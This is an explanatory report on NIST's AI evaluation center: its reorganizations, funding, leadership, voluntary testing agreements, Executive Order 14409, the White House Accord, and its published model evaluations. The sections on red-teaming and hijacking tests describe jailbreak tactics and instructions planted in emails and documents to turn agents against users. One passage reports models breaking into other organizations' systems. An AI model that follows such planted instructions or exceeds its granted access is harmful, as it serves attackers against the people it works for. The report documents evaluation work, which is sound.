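# NIST's role in evaluating AI models and whether it can require companies to run particular tests

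## What is NIST, and what does it mean to evaluate an AI model?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the United States government's measurement agency and part of the Department of Commerce. It was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Laboratories, factories and hospitals trace the accuracy of their instruments to NIST's standards, and businesses in many countries follow its cybersecurity guidance. Since 2023, NIST has also housed a small unit that tests the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them. Companies take part in this testing voluntarily.

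NIST describes itself as a "non-regulatory federal agency," and the engineering society IEEE explains in *NIST* that the agency does not enforce its standards on industry. NIST's voluntary documents become binding only when another authority requires their use. A federal information security statute requires federal agencies to follow NIST's cybersecurity guidelines, and according to the reference site PolicyRisk, some private companies adopt the guidelines because a regulator requires it.

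### One unit, three names

The Biden administration created the testing unit in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, its aim was to lead American work on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report refers to the unit as "the Center" throughout its history.

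Lutnick presented the 2025 change as a break in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, complaining of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promising that innovators would no longer face such limits. The statement's mission list is narrower than "safety and trust" suggests. It directs the Center to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, on the capabilities and hidden weaknesses of foreign systems, and on resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. But the core work continued. FedScoop noted at the time that the Center would keep evaluating capabilities and vulnerabilities and would remain industry's main contact in government. A few days earlier, *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (Axios, 2025) had reported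 on a draft announcement that left the responsibilities largely unchanged, though the administration later dropped the name it used.

The 2026 change was smaller still. In September, President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and NIST changed its wording to match. The mission list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that the new list refers to "NIST staff" instead of the Information Technology Laboratory, a branch of NIST with its own AI measurement programs. In both versions, the standards and the agreements with developers are voluntary. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence*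 (2017), also used the new term by the end of September.

A larger change came from Executive Order 14409, on the security of advanced AI, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, pointed out that the order gives the classified benchmarking of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and that these agencies also set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). The order uses that term for a model with cyber capabilities above a classified level. The Center's mission list includes leading unclassified evaluations, so the Center keeps its stated job while other agencies handle the most sensitive measurements.

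NIST also does a good deal of AI testing outside the Center. Its Information Technology Laboratory studies deepfakes and the effects of AI systems in use. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes a program that starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety. A consortium of outside organizations, launched in 2024 with about 200 industry partners, helps develop measurement methods. It too dropped "Safety" from its name in 2026 (The National, 2026).

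### Money, staff and directors

Congress gave the Center $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Center also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. The loan covers both fiscal 2025 and 2026, so IFP, a think tank that argues for a larger Center, puts the 2026 budget at about $15 million. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, and unless Congress or the department finds new money, the Center's budget will fall back to roughly its appropriation.

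Nearly all estimates of the Center's needs are higher. The President requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. H.R. 9363, a House bill to write the Center into law, would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said at a hearing that the Center needed closer to $100 million. IFP estimates that a minimal version would cost $26 million, and that one able to carry out all its tasks under the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. IFP is an advocate, and its estimates rest on assumptions about pay and team size, but they are at least itemized.

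Comparisons with Britain's AI Security Institute, the nearest foreign equivalent, depend on whether the loan is counted. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, used a figure of $10 million for the Center's budget and put it at about one-eighth of the British one. The newsletter Transformer used $15 million and put British funding at almost six times the American. Both ratios imply a British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

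The size of the Center's staff is less clear. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's staff at more than three times the Center's in July 2026, and the Associated Press has since reported departures. NIST's careers page lists six teams, covering the security of AI agents, the use of AI in real settings, chemistry and biology, cyber, the assessment of frontier models, and partnerships. The page gives no headcount, and none of the teams was hiring as of September 30. Pay is part of the difficulty in hiring. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the same House hearing that the experts the Center needs could easily earn more in industry. Transformer nonetheless reports that the Center is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

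Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and he was out within days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that he was removed after the White House learned he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a compatible account from the department, which said it had selected another person, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through onboarding. Fall resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the Associated Press reported that the post still had no permanent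 head.

### Who controls the Center

Sources give conflicting descriptions of the Center's status. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* calls it "a research unit reporting directly to the NIST Director", while the Associated Press describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department.

NIST correctly describes CAISI as part of NIST. When Lutnick announced CAISI, the Commerce Department stated that it would "continue to operate within NIST", and NIST's acting director at the time repeated those words in slides for an advisory committee (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*). A June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would allow the Commerce Secretary to study whether to establish CAISI as an agency of the department, which would be pointless if it already were one. Even the Associated Press refers to NIST as CAISI's "parent institute" and mentions that NIST's head is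 also CAISI's acting director. Transformer notes that no law codifies CAISI's responsibilities, so an administration is free to rearrange them.

In practice, however, the Center's reporting lines have shifted from the formal chart toward the White House. In October, the Reuters article *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior Center officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the Center. On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who would not give their names, and the White House did not answer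 its specific questions. NIST last updated its careers page before either report appeared, so the page does not rebut them.

The two reports are consistent with each other and with an earlier sign. In June, Budd asked that the Center be free to continue its work and to publish its research, which it had reportedly just been ordered to stop doing. He addressed the request to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick. It seems likely that the White House has had a large say over the Center for most of 2026, although no public document sets out the arrangement. The Center is not independent under either the formal or the informal line of authority. Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might alter or mute findings, while others thought that closeness to the President could bring the Center prominence and money. Cairncross has since lost his post to Kirsten Davies,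 as Hindustan Times reported in *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, and it is unknown whether she will take over his part in running the Center.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections work. A simple example is a test of whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in software, which is close to the daily work of the Center's cyber team.

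The tester sets up an isolated computer that runs a program with a known flaw, and hides a secret string of characters where the program should never reveal it. The model gets the program's code, some tools and an instruction to obtain the string. To succeed by the intended route, it must find the flaw and write an exploit, which is an input that makes the program do something its developers did not intend. The tester repeats this with dozens of programs, easy and hard, and the model's score is the share it solves.

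That score needs checking because the model may have obtained the string by a shortcut, such as finding a copy the tester left accessible, or may have failed because the task was faulty. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that an AI agent could, for example, book a flight correctly but make a serious mistake along the way, which only someone who reads all the steps would notice. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check for such problems.

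A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the tester did not try very hard to bring it out. That effort, called elicitation, can involve better prompts, better tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. Results also depend heavily on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps, and testers have to experiment to find the setup that works best. The number of attempts alone can change the result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of exploiting a certain flaw on any one try, and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one try, about 40% for ten and about 92% for fifty. A tester who stops after one try will probably record a failure, even though an attacker would have no reason to stop there.

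Publicly released models also have safeguards, which include training to refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring for misuse. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, so ability and safeguards need separate tests. Evaluators usually test safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model do harm or fail. For example, a red-teamer seeking an exploit might claim to own the vulnerable program or split the request into pieces that look innocent. Getting past safeguards in this way is called jailbreaking. A company's terms of service normally forbid it, so the Center's agreements with developers include a waiver.

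The effort testers put in matters as much in security testing as in elicitation. In slides from March, NIST (2026) warned that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt. The Center has built an automated system that varies its attacks, keeps the most effective ones and measures how much effort it takes to break a model.

### Four powers over testing

Debates about government testing of AI often run together four powers that a government might hold. The software-flaw test shows how they differ.

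| Power | What the government could do | What the company would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving results | Read the company's score on its own test | Whether to test at all, by what method and with how much effort |
| Getting access to a model | Run its own software-flaw test on the model | What its own staff test |
| Requiring some test | Act against a company that did no cyber testing | Which programs, which tools, how many attempts |
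| Choosing the test | Fix the programs, the tools and the number of attempts | Little beyond carrying out the instructions |

Companies can provide results and access voluntarily or because a law requires it. The Center gets both through voluntary agreements, and Transformer observes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it. A law can impose a disclosure duty, which requires companies to report the tests they have done, or a testing duty, which requires them to test even if they can choose which tests to run.

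Access to a model does not give the government control over how a company tests it, though the two are easily confused. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10 would make access compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to open covered models to the NSA before release and hand over information about their own safety tests. The NSA could then run its own tests, but compulsory access and reporting would not by themselves let it dictate which tests a company's staff must run. The bill would also generally make release depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, which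 would give the government power over deployment but not necessarily over how companies test.

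## What have AI companies agreed to let the government test?

Five American AI developers have agreed to let the Center test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The White House has since added a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities and a voluntary pact in which companies promise to police themselves. NIST has only an advisory role in the framework, and the pact assigns no federal agency to check compliance.

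### The agreements with the Center

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, the 2024 agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include other frontier developers.

The agreements of May 5, 2026 brought in three of those developers. NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the Center would evaluate the companies' models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. Developers "frequently" give the Center versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can measure the models' abilities separately from their safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments,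 where evaluators can use secret government material.

Evaluators from other agencies may also take part in this work, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that the Center convenes from across government. A company that signs with the Center is therefore opening its models to officials beyond the Center's own small staff.

NIST also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies these as the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not specify the changes, but they probably follow the priorities in Lutnick's 2025 mission list.

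Anthropic renegotiated while it was in open conflict with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk in March because it would not lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were still running in May. Anthropic nonetheless continued to share unreleased models with the Center, which suggests that the company saw some value in the arrangement, or at least some disadvantage in ending it.

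Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the work under its agreement would include testing the company's frontier models, assessing safeguards and reducing national security and large-scale public safety risks. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* also reports that Microsoft made a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute.

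### What is not public, and whether a company can leave

NIST's announcement includes few of the terms normally found in a contract. It does not state how long the agreements last, how they can be ended, what the Center may keep after a test, or whether it may publish the results. It also does not set a minimum period of access before release or specify whether the Center receives a copy of the model or only a connection to it. The announcement describes the use of versions with reduced safeguards as common practice, but it is unclear whether any agreement requires a company to supply them.

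No federal law or known term of the agreement stops a company from withdrawing. The unpublished texts could include a notice period or similar condition, but no penalty for leaving is publicly known. A company could also stay in the agreement and provide less, for example by delivering a model only a few days before launch or only with its safeguards switched on. Outsiders would struggle to notice because they do not know what the company promised.

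The Associated Press has reported that AI companies can limit the access of private evaluation firms and do without their work. Nothing on the public record gives the Center a stronger legal position than those firms have.

Companies have reasons to stay in the agreements, since the Center's feedback can help them improve their products and they benefit from the government's goodwill. Refusing might also lead to stricter requirements. Tom's Hardware noted that the May agreements came one day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The administration later required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might look at how such steps affect companies' willingness to cooperate.

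### Where Meta stands

The May agreements did not include Meta, although Tom's Hardware described them as covering every major American frontier lab. In late June, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) reported that Meta was the only major developer not sharing its models with the government, and that there were hopes of signing an agreement soon. No public report since then shows that Meta has signed one.

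A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the White House had invited the company to the August meeting on the new testing framework, and Meta signed the White House Accord in September. Neither gives the Center access to Meta's models. Unless Meta has signed an unannounced agreement, the Center has no standing arrangement to test them before release.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 four weeks after the May agreements. It created a second route for government testing, under different agencies and limited to cyber capabilities. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers testing.

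Section 3 gave three cabinet members 60 days to set up the process: the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the NSA's director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary, who was to act through NIST's director.

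Their first task was to develop the classified cyber benchmark. The order leaves the threshold for a covered frontier model to the NSA's director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other defense officials. NIST's director can advise on the design of the process but is not listed among the officials to be consulted on the threshold, and so has no guaranteed say in it.

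The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so a company that submits a model is not guaranteed to learn how the model performed.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework that gives developers three options. A developer can first ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition of a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before trusted partners receive the model. This access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

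Thirty days is the maximum period of access, so a company that allows two days still complies with the order, whatever terms the unpublished framework may contain. The period is counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public can use the model. News accounts often shorten this to a 30-day review before release, which is misleading on both points.

The third option is for the developer to work with the government to choose the trusted partners. The order does not define that term, but it says early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. An earlier section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might receive advanced cyber tools. The logic is that defenders who get early access to a model good at finding software flaws can repair their systems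 before attackers have the same help.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and the order separately preserves any authority that agencies hold under other laws. Of the four powers over testing, Section 3 covers only access, and it does not address how a company should test its own models.

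The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order relies on existing appropriations and does not make clear which organizations have the resources and the appropriate role to develop the benchmark.

### The framework that nobody outside has read

The agencies finished the framework on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a White House official announced its completion at the start of August. The administration arranged to brief leading developers on August 4. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

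The White House told the public almost nothing about the tests. Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the metrics or how agencies would report results. OpenAI said it had asked the administration to make the Commerce Department's AI safety specialists central to any cyber testing, which would have given the Center a larger role than the order does. There is no public sign that the administration agreed.

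People familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and would exempt lower-cost AI software, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that OpenAI had submitted its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. It also found no requirement to release results or disclose which companies had taken part.

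Attempts to obtain the framework itself have failed so far. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But by early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had since declined in writing to give the group key documents.

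### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. The Accord concerns how companies supervise themselves and does not give the government access to any model.

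Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control. A company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent board committee should oversee the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

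The Accord has no legal force and no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding." It does not name the auditors or set technical standards for what they must test. An audit under the Accord can therefore differ considerably from an evaluation by the Center. An auditor could conclude that a company's controls work as intended without independently measuring what the company's model can do.

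The signatories also differ from the companies that have agreements with the Center. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Meta and Nvidia among the six signatories, but not Microsoft.

| Company | Announced agreement with the Center | Signed the Accord in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes |
| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes |
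| Google | May 2026, through Google DeepMind | Yes |
| xAI | May 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | No |
| Meta | None | Yes |
| Nvidia | None | Yes |

*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) likens the Accord to the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023. Sanger writes that the new commitments go further in one respect, because companies agreed to place outside experts inside their development process, with the power to raise the alarm. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known pledges alone would not be enough and had followed them with an executive order. Buchanan, who has since consulted for Anthropic and other firms, argues that the case for government action is now stronger.

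The Accord's signatories agreed to some deadlines when they met administration officials in early December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date. These deadlines will make it easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor does good work.

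The Accord affects the Center mostly indirectly. It does not cancel the Center's agreements, but it encourages companies to buy evaluations from auditors they choose and to develop standards among themselves. Developing voluntary standards with industry is also part of the Center's mission. Logan Koepke of the civil rights and technology nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies set up their own systems or hire outside evaluators. The administration has not answered publicly.

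### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the Accord, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department or NIST.

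The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The report is due around February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), relaying Reuters, adds that the Force will examine how companies report AI-related breaches and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing authorities.

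These announcements neither give the Force a testing program nor end the Center's. The Center has also continued to issue guidance, including voluntary practices released in October with the NSA and CISA for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But the Force will now recommend what the federal government's role should be, and the Center's parent department is not represented among the Force's leaders. The Center's influence on that recommendation will depend on whether Clayton's group asks for its help.

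Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, sees a pattern in the appointments of Clayton and Michael. He told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's membership is some evidence against this view, because his agency works on consumer protection.

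### Is voluntary testing good enough?

Defenders of the voluntary approach can point to access that no federal statute provides. By May 2026, the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies had let officials work with versions that had their safeguards removed, which are among a developer's most sensitive assets. It seems plausible that companies share these more readily with an agency that cannot fine them, but nobody has tested how they would behave if the law required it.

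Another advantage of the agreements is that they can be changed quickly. NIST says it drafted them to be flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI, and it could renegotiate the earlier ones without waiting for Congress. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes a similar argument for the Accord, because rules set in advance tend to become too prescriptive. It adds that the FTC might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise, so a voluntary commitment could still have some force. The FTC argument is much weaker for the Center's agreements and the August framework, because the public does not know what the companies promised. Even Cato, which is generally skeptical of regulation, complains that the Accord does not make clear when and how the government may intervene.

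Critics have two main complaints, about coverage and secrecy. On coverage, the Congressional Research Service warned that the order's approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to identify risks. Some evidence already supports the first two concerns. Meta has no announced agreement with the Center, and the order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model with dangerous biological knowledge but limited hacking ability. The Center's own agreements are broader, but they bind only the companies that sign. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether 30 days is long enough, because no one has published what the tests involve.

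The argument over secrecy is more evenly matched. Semafor's columnist defends it because he thinks the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, including offensive and defensive cyber capabilities that it would want to keep private. He also doubts that anyone can yet certify a model as safe, so he thinks the government is not hiding much. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims, which a secret process cannot do, and that secrecy invites suspicion that a model passed or failed for political reasons. The article accepts that some details should stay classified but sees no justification for withholding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

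The critics have the stronger argument. The order requires a classified benchmark but not a secret framework. There may be a reason to withhold the exact threshold, since a developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below it, but that reason doesn't apply to the procedure for taking part.

Secrecy also puts small developers at a disadvantage. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to big companies. A small developer that missed the preview has to decide whether to join the program without having read its terms. The public also cannot tell which companies have declined, because participants do not have to identify themselves.

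## What does NIST do with a model, and what has it found?

The White House keeps its testing framework secret, but the Center has published detailed reports on several models that explain its methods well enough for readers to follow an evaluation from start to finish. Since 2025, these reports have covered Chinese models. For American models, the public learns about the Center's findings mostly from what the companies choose to disclose.

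### One evaluation from start to finish

NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives the fullest account of the Center's procedure. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. The Center downloaded it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers without needing Z.ai's permission. The Center used cloud services to access the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same report. To test models like these before release or without their filters, it needs the developer's help.

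Staff then checked that they had set the model up properly, because a configuration error can make a model look weaker than it is. They used the settings Z.ai recommends and reproduced the company's own scores on two public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. This check would probably have caught a serious error.

The evaluation covered general ability, hacking ability, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. It did not cover chemical weapons, although they are on the Center's mission list.

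The Center tested models' hacking ability with two public sets of tasks. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a flawed version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for each stage it reaches, so the test can distinguish between models that would all fail under all-or-nothing scoring. CTF-Archive, which the Center developed, contains 285 difficult puzzles in which a model must find a hidden string.

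The Center also keeps some tests private. In one of them, PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. Developers cannot train on tasks they have never seen, even by accident, so a private test is a better check on a company's claims. NIST's testbed program outside the Center also hides its data from the developers whose image-analysis models it tests, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026).

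The next step is elicitation. In most multi-step tests, the Center gave every model the same agent software and the same budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The budget for the hacking puzzles was one million tokens, with the tokens a model wrote counting in full and those it read counting for much less. Prompts also affected scores, and on math problems GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

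Equal budgets make comparisons fair, but they may not show the most a model can do. NIST acknowledges that its scores on one well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and budgets. The Center's scores are therefore better evidence of how models rank than of what a determined attacker could get a model to do.

When the Center measured the American models' abilities, it turned off system-level safeguards, such as the filters around a model, but left the models' refusal training in place. When it measured safeguards, it tested American models with the filters on, as they are for the public.

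To combine the benchmarks, the Center borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. The Center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. The method makes the simplifying assumption that the same tasks are hard for every model. GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 American model in overall ability and a February 2026 one in hacking ability, which the Center fitted separately.

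To test safeguards, the Center sent each model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It also graded how much relevant detail the answers contained, since a jailbroken model may comply without giving anything useful. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that the Center gave it without openly malicious wording, so the first test alone would have made its safeguards look much stronger.

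In the hijacking tests, the Center planted instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to see whether an AI agent would start working for an attacker. It tried 31 public attacks and then used its automated system to develop new ones against each model. This approach follows NIST's conclusion from the Center's earlier experiments that evaluations need to adapt and that repeated attempts give more realistic results. GLM-5.2 resisted all the public attacks. It also withstood the automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

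The Center normally reports flaws to an American partner, which decides whether to fix them. Nothing indicates that Z.ai received such feedback. The Center completed this assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

### What the published evaluations found

The Center's first published evaluations were of American models. In late 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. NIST still lists the reports among the Center's publications. Both models are long out of date, but the reports show that the Center can publish results on an American company's model without losing the company's cooperation.

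The Center's focus moved to Chinese models in 2025, when Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of them. The first was NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released that September. The Center tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

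The security gaps were wider. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked passwords.

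Lutnick presented the report as showing that "American AI dominates," which might make a reader wary of the results. But the Center has also published findings that favor Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, released in December 2025, reports that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 93.1% on a set of competition math problems, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. It was much weaker at hacking, scoring 40% on one benchmark to GPT-5's 73.5%.

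The cost comparison also shifted in DeepSeek's favor. In 2025, the Center found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

That result comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), which placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. The Center used nine benchmarks in five domains and did not choose them on the basis of results, so it could not simply pick the tests on which DeepSeek did badly. Six of the nine show where the models differ:

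| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition math) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (private, rewriting programs) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset |

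V4 Pro is close to the American models in math and science but far behind them on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, the two tests that the Center considers held out and uncontaminated. Training on material similar to the public tests may therefore explain part of the difference between the Center's verdict and DeepSeek's. It probably does not explain all of it, since V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public.

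On the combined scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points means V4 Pro's odds of solving a task are about one-fourteenth of GPT-5.5's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 7% of the time. But the eight-month estimate depends on the mix of tests. The Center weights its five domains equally, and a suite with more math would have shown a smaller gap.

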